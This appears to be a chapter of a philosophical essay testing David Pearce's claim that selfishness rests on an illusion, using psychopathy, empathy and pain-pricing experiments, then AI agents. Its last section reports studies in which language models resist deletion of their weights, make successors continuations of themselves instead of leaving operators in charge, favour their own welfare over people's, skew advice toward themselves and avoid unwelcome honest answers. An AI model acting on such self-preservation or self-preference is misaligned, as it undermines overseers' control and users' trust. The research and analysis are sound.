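Moral realism doesn't settle whether Martin is wrong to think that self-interested reasons always outweigh impartial ones, because realists disagree about which reasons there are. If he is right, Pearce's considerate diner, Jill, has been making a mistake. Parfit thought that we have both kinds of reasons and that neither always outweighs the other. In one of his cases, you can save either yourself or a stranger from a shipwreck. Suppose you would live another 30 years and she would live another 32. Parfit thought that your strong reason to keep your 30 years could outweigh the weak moral reason to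 gain the extra two. Singer and de Lazari-Radek object that the stranger also has a strong interest in surviving, so the comparison should be between 30 years and 32. If Parfit is right, Martin is still wrong, but he could correct his belief and remain quite selfish.

Nell is the hardest to accuse of a false belief. Even if she acts as though her pain mattered more, she need not believe that it does. A baby who cries for milk at night acts as though its hunger mattered more than its parents' sleep, but it has no views on the subject. If all reasons are impartial, Nell is failing to respond to a reason she has. That failure may be serious, and even irrational, without being an error about the world.

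Parfit describes a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, and thinks this indifference is irrational. He says explicitly that the man makes no mistake about how much the pain will hurt or who will feel it, and that the man knows the days of the week are only a convention. If Parfit is right, a preference can be irrational even when the person who has it is right about all the ordinary facts. A realist could criticise Nell's selfishness in the same way, but would then have to give up Pearce's diagnosis, because the fault would lie in what she cares about and not in her picture of the world.

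### From moral belief to motive

A realist might hope to persuade Nell of what she doesn't yet believe, that all reasons are impartial and that she has most reason to hand over the dose. But she will hand it over only if the belief moves her. Many philosophers think it must, at least to some extent. De Lazari-Radek and Singer are among them, and in a passage Schultz quotes, they say that moral motivation begins with the rational judgement that an act is right, and that this judgement brings its own desires with it. If desires are beliefs about reasons, as Gregory thinks, Nell's new belief would itself be a desire to hand over the dose.

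However, Singer and de Lazari-Radek also distinguish normative reasons, which a person can have regardless of what she wants, from motivating reasons, which require a desire. The distinction lets them say that Nell has a reason to help the stranger even though she doesn't care about him. It also means that having the reason doesn't explain how she would come to act on it.

How far a moral belief would change what someone does depends on how strongly such beliefs are linked to motivation. They don't always prevail, since plenty of people eat meat while believing that they shouldn't. A weaker claim is that a moral belief always provides some motivation, but Nell would give up the dose only if this motivation raised the weight she gives the stranger's pain above one-third. A third claim is that the belief prevails in anyone who is *fully rational*. That may be true, but partly because we wouldn't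 call a person fully rational if she ignored what she took to be her strongest reasons. We would still have to find out whether very intelligent agents are fully rational in this sense.

Some recent critics of the orthogonality thesis think that a superintelligence would discover moral truths and act on them. They assume there are such truths, and point out that a superintelligence would be good at reasoning in general. It would know the truths of calculus and that no bachelor is married, although it couldn't observe these truths the way it observes a stone. They think it would be odd if it could discover every sort of truth except moral ones. It would act on the moral truths, they say, because people who fail to do what they know they should are suffering from weakness of will, which a perfectly rational mind wouldn't have. On their view, clever psychopaths don't refute this, because being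 clever isn't the same as being perfectly rational.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a more cautious version of this argument. In the usual story, the paperclip maximiser masters human moral philosophy to deceive us but never uses what it has learned to question its own goal. Aaronson admits that this could happen but denies that it obviously would.

The claim about knowledge resembles de Lazari-Radek and Singer's idea that reason comes as a package, and it has a similar weakness. A machine with false beliefs about calculus will eventually contradict itself or build a bridge that falls down. But an egoist can avoid contradiction, as Broad showed, and her egoism won't make her worse at building bridges. A superintelligence that reasoned perfectly from selfish assumptions might just reach a more coherent form of selfishness. Some moral realists accept this and conclude that finding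 moral truths takes good starting points as well as intelligence. Others reply that reflection can also reveal new truths, as when somebody comes to see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. Perhaps it can, but Sidgwick reflected on egoism and benevolence for decades and still believed in both.

The claim about motivation is even weaker. A weak-willed man who lights a cigarette after deciding to stop smoking already has some motive to stop. Nell has no such conflict. If she learned that she had most reason to give up the dose, she might regard this as an interesting fact about reasons and swallow the tablet. A superintelligence that resembled her could do the same. Its critics could fairly call it irrational, but that would not give it a motive to act differently.

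## Experiments on people: attention to self, perspective-taking and beliefs about the self

Psychologists can't test a superintelligence, but they can test people who seem to know that others are suffering and don't mind. In a 2013 argument on LessWrong, a critic offered psychopaths as a counterexample to Pearce's theory. The critic said that a psychopath may read other people's feelings better than most of us do, and uses what he learns to manipulate them. Pearce replied that psychopaths are deluded because they never see through the egocentric illusion, whereas most people occasionally do. The critic thought psychopaths might see through it and not care, and found it hard to say what they were deluded about if they put themselves first and got what they wanted.

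Pearce explained that he meant a fundamental misunderstanding of the nature of the world. A misunderstanding that deep should lead psychopaths to make mistakes about other people. If the critic is right, psychopaths should answer questions about other people as well as anyone else does, and differ only in their choices.

### How well psychopathic people read minds

Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes callousness, manipulativeness and impulsiveness. People have these traits to different degrees, so researchers can look for them in students as well as in prisoners. They also test psychopathic people's theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else thinks, wants or feels. A participant might have to spot the tactless remark in a story, or choose the word that best describes the expression in a photograph of a pair of eyes.

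Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, pooled 42 studies with 7,463 participants. People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse on theory of mind tests. The correlation was −0.126, so psychopathic traits account for less than 2 per cent of the variation in scores. For comparison, earlier reviews of schizophrenia found effects of about 0.5.

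The deficit Pearce predicted exists, but it is very small compared with the callousness it is meant to explain. It may also be partly an effect of callousness, since people who care little about others have less reason to learn how other people think, and may not try hard when a researcher asks them about a character in a story.

The evidence doesn't establish the critic's view either. In samples from prisons, forensic hospitals and psychiatric institutions, the correlation was −0.107, with a margin of error from −0.237 to 0.023. That range is compatible with no deficit, but also with one almost twice as large as the overall figure. Most of the individual studies were much too small to tell. Song and colleagues calculated that a typical study had about a 22 per cent chance of detecting an effect of this size, and that a study would need about 388 participants to raise the chance to 80 per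 cent. Many papers reporting normal mind-reading in psychopaths are therefore weak evidence that it is normal.

A more recent study, Gillespie and Abu-Akel's *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors* (2025), points the other way. In it, 92 healthy young adults, most of them women, watched a short film about four friends having dinner and answered questions about what the characters were thinking and feeling. Participants who scored higher for meanness, a trait that includes callousness and a readiness to exploit people, made fewer mistakes, and in particular were less likely to read too much into what the characters did. This is what the critic would expect of a good manipulator. But the average meanness score was 44, and the highest was 57. That average seems oddly high for a group made up partly of students, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies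 on it.

Knowing what someone feels is different from sharing the feeling, and studies that measure both tend to find that people with psychopathic traits have more trouble with sharing. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a 2024 review, describes an experiment by Lockwood and colleagues with 110 adults. Those with more psychopathic traits responded less to other people's emotions but were no worse at taking their perspectives. Autistic traits showed the reverse pattern, so people can be poor at either one without being poor at the other. *Researchers map specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study in which highly callous people struggled to feel what others felt, while highly antisocial people mainly struggled to understand other people's perspectives.

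If callous people know what others feel without sharing the feeling, the critic's description fits them rather well. Pearce would say that someone who doesn't feel another's pain doesn't fully know it. But that is his philosophical argument about knowledge of experience again, and we can't settle it by testing people's perspective-taking.

### Taking a viewpoint without trying

In the tests Song and colleagues reviewed, participants are told to think about someone else's mind. Outside the laboratory, a person who can take another's viewpoint may seldom do it without being told to. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, looked for this difference between ability and unprompted use in 106 men in an American prison. Twenty-two scored high enough to count as psychopathic and 28 had low scores.

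The men did a task in which a cartoon figure stands in a room, facing one wall, with dots on one or both of the walls. On some trials the participant says how many dots the figure can see. This is harder when there are dots behind the figure's back, because the participant's own view gets in the way. On other trials he says how many dots he can see himself, and can ignore the figure. But most people are slower to report their own view when the figure sees a different number, as if they had counted the figure's dots too without meaning to.

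The psychopathic men took the figure's viewpoint as well as the other prisoners did when asked to, but it interfered with them less than it did with the others when they had to report their own. Men who showed less interference tended to have more assault charges.

This is probably the best experimental evidence that psychopathic people are self-centred in how they process information, and not only in what they choose. But it doesn't show that they have a false picture of anything. They answered accurately when asked about the figure's view. They differed from the ordinary prisoners only when the task was to report what they themselves could see, and on those trials the irrelevant viewpoint distracted the ordinary prisoners. In the mountain hut, a psychopathic man might need a reminder about the stranger's ribs, like the forgetful Ruth, but the reminder might not make him care about them.

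It is also unclear whether the task measures anything about minds. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, a 2018 paper that Santos co-wrote, reports that Nielsen and colleagues found the same kind of interference when they replaced the figure with an arrow or a two-coloured block. The effect was strongest with the figure, and it correlated with self-reported empathy only in that case, so it may be partly social. But an arrow has no perspective to take, and anything that points at a wall may draw the eye there. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* reports evidence that children and adults don't automatically take the figure's viewpoint when the task is made easier.

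If the interference comes from a general pull on attention, the psychopathic men may just be unusually good at ignoring whatever is irrelevant to their task. Newman and colleagues had already found something like this in 2010, when they measured how strongly 125 male prisoners startled at signs of a coming electric shock. The psychopathic prisoners seemed fearless while concentrating on something else, but reacted normally when the task made them attend to the threat. Someone who overlooks danger to himself in this way does not seem to be treating himself as the centre of the universe.

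Another experiment comes closer to Pearce's idea that selfish people perceive the world egocentrically. Bresin, Boyd and colleagues (2012), in *Egocentric Perceptions of the Environment in Primary, but not Secondary, Psychopathy*, gave 80 American students a task designed to detect egocentric perception of their surroundings. Students who scored high for primary psychopathy, the callous and manipulative part of psychopathy, perceived things egocentrically. Pearce could fairly cite this result. But the students who scored low did not show the effect, though they presumably still kept most of their money for themselves. This is a difficulty for his view that everybody has the illusion.

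### Directing attention to someone in pain

Some experiments have used pictures or films of people being hurt. In the 2024 study *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing*, 100 female students looked at photographs of injuries while scalp electrodes recorded a brain response that reflects sustained attention to things that matter to the viewer. The more callous students showed a weaker response when they imagined that the injury was someone else's, but callousness made no difference when they looked at the same kind of photograph and imagined that the injury was their own.

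If psychopaths merely fail to notice suffering, an instruction to attend to it should restore their concern. Two studies from 2013 that used brain scans to measure concern reached different conclusions about whether it does. Meffert and colleagues showed films of hands touching and hurting each other to 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men. The offenders' brains responded less at first, but the gap shrank considerably when the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling. Decety, Chen and colleagues, in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 prisoners, 37 of whom scored high for psychopathy, and concluded that imagining another person in pain did not evoke empathy in the psychopathic men.

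If Meffert's result is the right one, at least some psychopaths can produce an ordinary response to another person's pain when they choose to, but usually they don't choose to. Pearce might call this a failure of attention, but what a man chooses to attend to depends partly on what he cares about. The offenders also didn't have to give anything up in the experiment, and even with a stronger response in the scanner, they might not have given up a painkiller for someone else.

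Many experimenters have told participants about someone in trouble, then asked some to imagine how that person feels and others to remain objective. Those who imagine the person's feelings report more concern. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe and colleagues, 2020) compared both instructions with no instruction to find out which was responsible for the difference. Telling people to imagine the victim's feelings hardly raised their concern above its usual level, while telling them to stay objective lowered it. Most people who hear about suffering are apparently already about as concerned as a request for empathy can make them, and they still favour themselves a good deal. That is hard to explain if self-favouring comes mainly from failing to picture other people's feelings.

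### The shape that means "you"

Attention also favours the self in people with few or no psychopathic traits. In a study published in 2012 by the psychologists Jie Sui, Xun He and Glyn Humphreys, participants were told that one shape, such as a triangle, stood for them, while a circle stood for a friend and a square for a stranger. A shape then appeared on a screen for about a tenth of a second with a word such as "you" or "friend", and participants pressed a key to say whether the two matched. They were faster and more accurate with the shape that stood for themselves, though they had learned the association only a few minutes earlier. Psychologists call this the self-prioritisation effect.

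Pearce could cite this effect as support. It is quick and involuntary, it occurs with an arbitrary triangle, and it persists even when people know the triangle is arbitrary. In these respects it resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion. But nobody who shows the effect believes that triangles are more important than squares. People make more mistakes about the stranger's shape, so self-relevance arguably makes them slightly less accurate about others, though only when they have a fraction of a second to look.

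Sui and Humphreys thought that self-relevance makes a shape more salient, much as a bright colour would. Later studies of whether it changes what people see have had mixed results. If self-relevance does make a shape stand out, people should notice the shape sooner when experimenters hide it behind a flickering pattern. Stein and colleagues found in 2016 that they didn't, but Macrae and colleagues found a year later that they did. Caughey and colleagues reported in 2021 that the advantage depends on the task and disappears when people don't have to think about whom the shape belongs to. Memory may also explain some of the advantage, because "the triangle is me" is easy to remember.

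People also respond faster to shapes that stand for a team they support or a large sum of money. They value both, so they may respond faster to the shape that stands for themselves because they already care about themselves. On that account, self-concern produces the salience, whereas Pearce needs something more like the reverse, with salience producing self-concern.

The task isn't well suited to testing whether people who show a larger effect give less away, which would help establish whether the effect has anything to do with selfishness. Liu and colleagues examined a large collection of earlier data in 2025 and found that the effect is robust in groups but that an individual's score is not very reliable, so someone who shows a large effect one week may show a small one the next. Even a very unselfish person would probably show the effect, since she also needs to know quickly which things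 are hers.

### Monks, students and their future selves

Śāntideva and Parfit hoped that people who stopped believing in a lasting self would become less afraid of death and more generous. In "Death and the Self" (2018), Shaun Nichols, Nina Strohminger and their colleagues looked for these effects in Tibetan Buddhist monastics, who should show them clearly if anyone does. They also questioned Westerners, Hindus, lay Tibetan Buddhists and lay Bhutanese Buddhists. On several measures, the monastics denied most firmly that the self continues over time.

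The researchers expected the monastics to be the least afraid of death, but they were the most afraid. The researchers also asked people whether they would agree to die sooner so that somebody else could live longer, and the monastics were the least willing of any group.

The study shows that a person can sincerely deny having a lasting self, after years of instruction, and still fear death and favour himself. It doesn't show that denying the self makes people selfish. The groups differed in religion, language, education and way of life, and any of these might explain the answers. A monk may be reluctant to give up a month of life because he believes that human life is a rare chance to make spiritual progress. The question was also hypothetical, and people don't always do what they say they would.

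Pearce could reply, as many Buddhists would, that agreeing with a doctrine is different from realising its truth through long meditation. A monk can win debates about the self while still feeling that he has one. On this view, the belief that matters is the implicit feeling, which instruction had not changed. This may be right, but if the monks' fear is the only evidence that they still have the feeling, the claim that they have it is no better supported than Pearce's claim of a hidden belief in a privileged viewpoint. A better test would follow monks over many years of meditation and measure the feeling separately from the fear.

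"Selfless Giving" (2013), by Daniel Bartels, Trevor Kvaran and Nichols, offers Pearce's side more support. In four studies, three of which involved real donations to charity, people who expected to change more as they grew older gave more to others. Some of the studies measured participants' existing beliefs about this, and others changed those beliefs by leading participants to think that a person's values and goals either last or don't. Because some studies changed the belief, the difference in giving can't be explained only by the sort of person who holds it.

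The experiment is a small version of the correction test, if we grant that people do change as much as the participants were led to think. The participants' belief about the self changed, and their self-favouring choices changed with it. But they may have come to care less about their future selves, rather than more about strangers. Suppose a student can keep £10 for next year or give it to someone to whom it would do twice as much good. She gives next year's self a weight of 1 and the stranger a weight of 0.4, so she compares 10 with 8 and keeps the money. Then she reads that she will be a different person by next year, and her weight on that person falls to 0.7. She now compares 7 with 8 and gives the money away, though she cares about the stranger no more than before.

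To separate the two explanations, researchers can offer people something to enjoy immediately, such as dinner tonight, and see whether they give some of it up. People who have come to care more about strangers should do so, while people who only care less about their future selves should keep it all, even if they would give away next year's money. Researchers can also look at behaviour that concern for one's future self normally restrains. Hershfield, Cohen and Thompson (2012) found that people who felt less connected to their future selves were more willing to lie and cheat, perhaps because the person who would face the consequences seemed like someone else. A weaker sense of a lasting self may therefore make people more generous to charities and less honest in business, and caring less about their future selves would explain both.

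### People who feel what they see

If feeling another's pain makes that pain impossible to disregard, as Pearce thinks, people with mirror-touch synaesthesia should be unusually kind. Ioumpa and colleagues (2019) compared 18 women who had the condition with a similar number of women of the same age who didn't. They verified the condition by testing how much seeing touch interfered with feeling it. When each woman divided money between herself and another player, the synaesthetes gave away more. They also reported stronger reactions to pictures of pain and touch, although their bodies didn't respond more strongly than the other women's.

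The result fits Pearce's view in one respect. The other player wasn't in pain, so the synaesthetes weren't paying to get rid of a copied pain, as the egoistic Ruth with the same condition would have been. They seem to have been more generous in general. But because the recipient wasn't having any striking experience, vivid knowledge of that person's experience is less likely to explain the giving.

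The sample was also very small, with only eighteen synaesthetes, all of them women, and people who volunteer for research on a condition that journalists associate with extraordinary empathy may want to live up to its reputation. In 2016, Baron-Cohen and colleagues found that people with mirror-touch synaesthesia did not have heightened empathy and that some of them were autistic. Even if Ioumpa's result holds up, the synaesthetes gave more than other people but did not behave as though there were no distinction between themselves and others, and they may still have favoured themselves.

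### What people will pay to spare a stranger

The most surprising result for either side is that people in one experiment seemed to favour strangers over themselves. Molly Crockett and colleagues (2014) paired up 160 volunteers who never met, and made one of each pair the decider. Deciders chose between different sums of money for themselves, with different numbers of painful electric shocks attached, which would go sometimes to the decider and sometimes to the stranger. On average, deciders gave up about 20p per shock to spare themselves and about 40p per shock to spare the stranger.

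These people gave the stranger's pain a weight of 2 only if they thought a shock would hurt him as much as it would hurt them. If that weight were typical of human beings, there would be little egocentric concern to explain. The price depends on how much the decider thinks the shock will hurt, as well as on how much she cares. She has felt the shocks and knows that she can stand them, but she doesn't know how the stranger is coping. If she counts her own pain from one shock as 1, the price she puts on the stranger's shock is 20p multiplied by the weight she gives his pain and by her estimate of that pain.

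| Weight on the stranger | Her estimate of his pain from one shock | What she will pay to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 40p |
| 1 | 2 | 40p |
| 0.5 | 4 | 40p |

The woman in the bottom row favours herself as much as Ruth did with a weight of 0.5. She pays extra because she overestimates how much the stranger suffers, and would pay less if she learned the truth. Correcting a factual mistake can therefore make a person more selfish, and a defender of the illusion claim has to allow for this. Participants may also pay because they would feel guilty about hurting someone for money. They took longer over decisions about the stranger, as people do when worried about doing wrong.

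Later work suggests that this extra concern for strangers comes in large part from a reluctance to do harm. Volz and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2017 and again found that people would forgo money to spare a stranger. But they added choices in which participants could take shocks themselves so that the stranger would get money, and people were very unwilling to do this. Hong Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the extra concern disappeared when participants had to *lose* money to prevent the shocks instead of passing up a gain, even though the stranger's pain was the same in both conditions.

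Drugs can also change how much people will pay. In 2015, Crockett and colleagues found that levodopa, which increases dopamine in the brain, reduced people's extra concern for the stranger, while the antidepressant citalopram made them pay more to prevent shocks to themselves or the stranger. The drugs may have altered how painful people imagined the shocks to be, but neither gave them any information about the stranger. In the 2014 study, people with more psychopathic traits would pay less to spare either the stranger or themselves. This is closer to a general indifference to pain than to an exaggerated sense of one's own importance.

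In all of these experiments the decider gave up money or received it, and nobody had to choose, as Ruth does, between two people's pain. A 2010 study by Hein and colleagues came closer. In it, 16 male football fans watched another man receive painful shocks and could offer to take half of his pain. The fans accepted more often if he supported their own team. Each fan had felt the shocks and could see the man receiving them, so ignorance and inattention are less plausible explanations here than in most studies. It is more natural to say that a fan cared less about a rival supporter than to say that he understood one stranger's pain but was under an illusion about another's because of the team that man supported. He may also have persuaded himself that rival supporters are tougher.

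A stricter version of this experiment would come close to the correction test. The decider would feel every shock first, see the other person's ratings of how much each one hurt, and watch his face throughout. The researchers would look for the point at which she would take the pain herself.

If every participant weighed the two pains equally, Pearce would have very good evidence about human beings. But human beings already have some sympathy for strangers, and full information might simply bring it out. The result would not show that every agent who knew the facts must weigh the pains equally, because an agent that had never had any sympathy could learn the same facts and still keep the dose.

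If most people instead went on favouring themselves, Pearce could say that they still hadn't fully known the other person's pain, because they had seen his face and his ratings but hadn't felt what he felt. Nobody has ever met Pearce's standard for being fully informed, so no experiment on human beings can show what someone who met it would want.

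## Artificial agents: what can be built and what tests of models show

Another way to test Pearce's claim is to describe a self-favouring artificial agent part by part and look for the part that contains the mistake. This is possible because an engineer can choose a machine's aims and leave out the sympathies and habits that no experimenter can remove from humans.

### An agent in two parts

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a defence of the orthogonality thesis, describes a classical design for a rational agent. One part predicts what would happen after each action the agent could take. Another part, the utility function, gives every outcome a score. The agent then takes the action *a* with the highest expected score:

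Σ *P*(*s* given *a*) × *U*(*s*)

*P* is the probability of each outcome *s*, and *U* is that outcome's score. If programmers supply *U* separately, they can replace it with any other utility function without changing the prediction or planning. Yudkowsky described his paperclip maximiser in much the same way. He added that it would apply the same rule to its own design, so it would give itself the capacity for pleasure only if that led to more paperclips.

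It is easy to write an egoistic version. Put a robot in the mountain hut with the stranger. Its leg is damaged, which counts as 3 on the scale that puts his pain at 9, and it has one charged battery, which can run either its repair kit or a device that would stop his pain. Its world-model includes these entries:

- If the battery goes into the repair kit, the leg will work and the stranger's pain will stay at 9.
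- If the battery goes into the device, his pain will stop and the leg will stay damaged.
- The damaged leg belongs to the robot that this program controls.
- The stranger's pain is as real as anything else in the hut, and he badly wants it to stop.
- The laws of nature don't mention this robot.

| Goal | Score if it repairs the leg | Score if it treats the stranger | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
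| Least damage to this robot | 0 | −3 | Repairs the leg |
| Least pain for the stranger | −9 | 0 | Treats the stranger |
| Least harm in total | −9 | −3 | Treats the stranger |

The five entries are the same in every row, and all of them are true. Pearce could add more, including, if moral realists are right, that the balance of reasons favours treating the stranger. The robot could use that entry to predict what moral philosophers will say, but its scores would stay the same.

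Pearce would probably answer that the robot has no entry for what pain is like, but a missing entry isn't a false one. A better objection is that nothing may be good or bad for an unfeeling robot, in which case it merely keeps itself in repair and isn't strictly an egoist. Giving the robot feelings, if an engineer knew how, would remove that objection. But nobody knows how to write down what such a robot would know about pain, so we would be back to the argument about knowledge of experience.

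Armstrong also has an argument that doesn't depend on this design. He thinks that if we can build human-level AI at all, we could give it any goal a human has ever had, from a saint's to a serial killer's, for instance by making a digital copy of that person's brain. Those goals include egoism. But a copy of a human egoist would also inherit any illusion the human had, so it would show only that selfish machines are possible. The robot in the hut is more useful for showing that they needn't be mistaken.

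### Systems that learn beliefs and goals together

Nobody builds chatbots this way. The language models behind them consist of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the models predict text well. Further training, known as post-training, shapes how they behave. Any beliefs and goals a model has are spread through the same weights, so engineers cannot simply replace *U* with another utility function. Armstrong concedes that neural networks and human beings have no clear, separate utility function.

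The online essay *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* goes further. Its author, who claims no academic credentials and wrote it with the help of an AI model, accepts that intelligence and goals can in principle vary independently, but thinks they are unlikely to do so in systems trained on human writing. The author argues that such systems would absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that it may not be possible to model the world comprehensively without forming values. As evidence, the author cites a loss of capability in models when people remove their safety training.

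The point about separability is reasonable, but it doesn't favour kindness, because human writing also records a great deal of selfishness, which a model might absorb just as deeply. Learning two things together also doesn't make one depend on the other. A woman who learned Italian in Naples may have come to love pizza there, but her love of pizza doesn't depend on knowing Italian. Similarly, if retraining a model to correct one of its beliefs also made it less selfish, the change in selfishness might have been a side effect of the retraining rather than a result of the corrected belief.

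There is also some evidence that people can measure and change a language model's preferences directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained simple statistical tools to estimate a model's preferences from its internal activity, and the tools were more accurate for larger models. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to situations outside the training. This still falls short of swapping *U* alone, since the retraining might also have changed the model's beliefs.

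### What "me" means when there are copies

The robot's goal mentioned "this robot", which was clear enough because there was only one, but software is harder to count. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) distinguishes five things that a language model's "I" might refer to: its weights, the process now running, its whole family of earlier and later versions, its goal, or its preferences. If the same weights were running elsewhere, deleting one copy would end at most the process.

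Suppose an agent wants to minimise harm to itself, and its owner is about to copy it from an old computer to a new one, leaving both copies running. Before the copying, the agent has to choose between damage of 3 to the copy on the old computer and damage of 9 to the copy on the new one. The damage will disrupt the affected copy's work but leave the file of weights intact.

| What "me" refers to | Harm to "me" if the old computer's copy suffers | Harm to "me" if the new computer's copy suffers | Which copy it chooses to harm |
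|---|---|---|---|
| The process on the old computer | 3 | 0 | The new one |
| The successor on the new computer | 0 | 9 | The old one |
| Every running copy | 3 | 9 | The old one |
| The file of weights | 0 | 0 | It has no preference |

The agent could know everything about both computers and still not know which row to use. There may be no further fact to discover, as in Parfit's case in which surgeons divide a man's brain.

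Whether the agent is making a mistake depends on how it came by its goal. A woman might leave her house "to my daughter" and then have a second daughter. If she wrote the will assuming she would only ever have one, her assumption was false. If she never thought about it, her will is just unclear. Similarly, an agent that wants to protect "the one future thing that will be me" falsely assumes there will be only one, and Hume would let us call its desire unreasonable. An agent whose goal says only "me" has an underspecified goal. If its programmers wrote "the process on the old computer", its goal is clear and assumes nothing false, though it may seem rather arbitrary.

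A court could repair the will by dividing the house between the daughters, but nobody would suggest dividing it among everyone in the street. Similarly, an agent that discovers it has copies has a reason to reconsider which of them its goal covers, but the discovery gives it no reason to include the stranger in the hut. The obvious repair is to count every copy, which produces a wider egoism. This could be worse for the stranger than narrow egoism. If a thousand copies each had a slightly damaged leg, all their claims on the battery would come before his.

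An egoist can be impartial between copies while it doesn't know which one it is. Suppose the copying has happened, each copy cares only about itself, and one of them has to choose which copy to damage before it knows which computer it is on. If it gives each possibility a probability of one-half, it expects harm of 1.5 from damaging the old computer's copy and 4.5 from damaging the new one's, so it chooses to damage the old computer's copy. If it then learns that it is on the old computer, it switches to damaging the other copy, which suffers a harm of 9. Learning a relevant truth about itself has made the agent less impartial.

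*Selves as Perspectives* draws on Buddhist ideas about knowledge to offer a more generous repair. It treats an agent as an active perspective that differs from other perspectives only in its objects. Such perspectives can be shared and have no fixed limits, so the agent could in principle respond to every being with care. An agent that thought of itself this way might well stop favouring one machine. But being able to care for every being doesn't oblige it to do so, and an agent with a list of its own copies can decline to without miscounting them.

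### Telling a model what it is

Hao and Ho tested what happens when a model learns a particular meaning of "I". For each meaning, they trained a separate version of each of five openly available models, using 1,200 short question-and-answer exchanges. One version, for example, learned that it was its weights and would end when no copy of them existed. The researchers removed any exchange that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement. They then gave the trained models a series of imaginary choices.

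| What the model learned it was | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Approves copying itself for no practical benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
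| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| The running process | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

Models that identified with something copyable became more willing to lose the current copy, provided that another survived, and more inclined to make new ones. This looks much more like wider egoism than impartiality. When they could configure a more capable successor, models that identified with their family, goal or preferences made it a continuation of themselves 43 to 48 per cent of the time. The untrained models did so 4 per cent of the time and otherwise left the operator in charge. None of the choices set a model's survival against harm to a person, so the experiment can't show how much weight the models would give to outsiders.

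These results seem to support the view that beliefs and goals are entangled, because purely descriptive training changed what the models chose. They also fit the two-part picture, since if the models already tended to protect whatever counted as "me", the training only had to change what "me" referred to. The pattern of refusals favours this reading. The version that identified with its weights rejected a proposal to delete them 45 percentage points more often than before, but its responses to most other proposed changes moved by no more than 12 points.

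Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found something similar without any retraining. They asked models to match their own names and rivals' names with good and bad words. On the ordinary website, GPT-4o favoured "GPT" over "Gemini" on 98 per cent of items. Through the interface that programmers use, it showed almost no preference, apparently because nothing there identified the model. When asked which model it was, it sometimes answered that it was Claude. When the researchers added a line stating that it was ChatGPT, it favoured "GPT" on 94 per cent of items, but only on 0.2 per cent when the line stated that it was Gemini.

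This is close to a test of what happens when a false self-locating belief is corrected. A GPT model that wrongly identifies itself as Gemini favours Gemini, and when told the truth, it favours GPT instead. As with the survivor of the train crash, the correction redirects the favouritism but doesn't remove it.

The same bias affected advice about people. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it gave a candidate for marketing manager who praised ChatGPT 5.17 on a seven-point scale and one who praised Gemini 4.98. When it was told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. The differences are small, but across all the decisions Lehr and colleagues tested, the answers favoured the option linked to the model's supposed identity about 66 per cent of the time, and an instruction to be neutral hardly reduced this. Praising a chatbot has little to do with being a good marketing manager, so these ratings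 contain errors, but the self-preference seems to cause the errors rather than result from them.

### The price of a model's own welfare

Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure self-favouring more directly. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, swapped the order to cancel out any habit of choosing the first option, and fitted a utility to each outcome. For a quantity *N* of some good, such as years of healthy life for a particular person, the utility usually fitted the curve

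*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

where *a* and *b* depend on whose good it is. Suppose *a* is 1 for both the model and a person, and *b* is 1.6 higher for the model. One year of the model's wellbeing is then worth about five of the person's, which amounts to giving the person a weight of 0.2. If *a* differs between them, the weight changes with the amount at stake and no single number describes it.

By this method, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of some people. It also valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model might deny such preferences if asked directly.

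Like Ruth's choices, these don't separate weight from estimate. It isn't even clear what a healthy year of life would be for a chatbot. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reviews later work that builds on this method to study AI wellbeing. It reports that the researchers claim only to have found "functional pleasure and pain" and take no position on whether models have experiences. If GPT-4o feels nothing, but its answers rest on a representation of itself as able to suffer, then its self-favouring includes a factual error of the kind Hume allowed for. This may be the most promising example for Pearce among existing machines. However, the mistake would be about whether anyone is in pain at all, and correcting it would not change any preference the model had for its own survival. The model might also only be imitating how people write about themselves.

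The answers also depend on the wording. The standard question described the options as "observations" and asked which "implied state of the world" the model preferred, so a model's answers might have reflected what each observation suggested about the rest of the world. A critic reworded the question and found that GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. In the online discussion that followed, one of the researchers reported that exchange rates moved much closer to equality when models reasoned before answering. Pearce could take this as a sign that reasoning corrects bias, but it may equally give a model time to apply egalitarian principles it learned in training.

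*The Pain Axis* (2026) reports a pattern of activity inside models that responds more strongly to harm directed at the model than to a user's suffering, by 1.03 on the paper's scale. Simpler systems that represent only the meanings of words showed a gap of at most 0.30. Grammar may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The descriptions of harm addressed the model as "you", but kind remarks that did the same scored −0.03, compared with 0.43 for harm and −0.35 for neutral text. A stronger response to harm directed at the model doesn't show that the model is mistaken about the user's suffering.

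*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose, because answers about imaginary outcomes have no consequences for a model. The models preferred shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as putting lists in alphabetical order, and avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, even if helpful. These are real choices, but preferring to alphabetise less is very different from taking the last painkiller for oneself.

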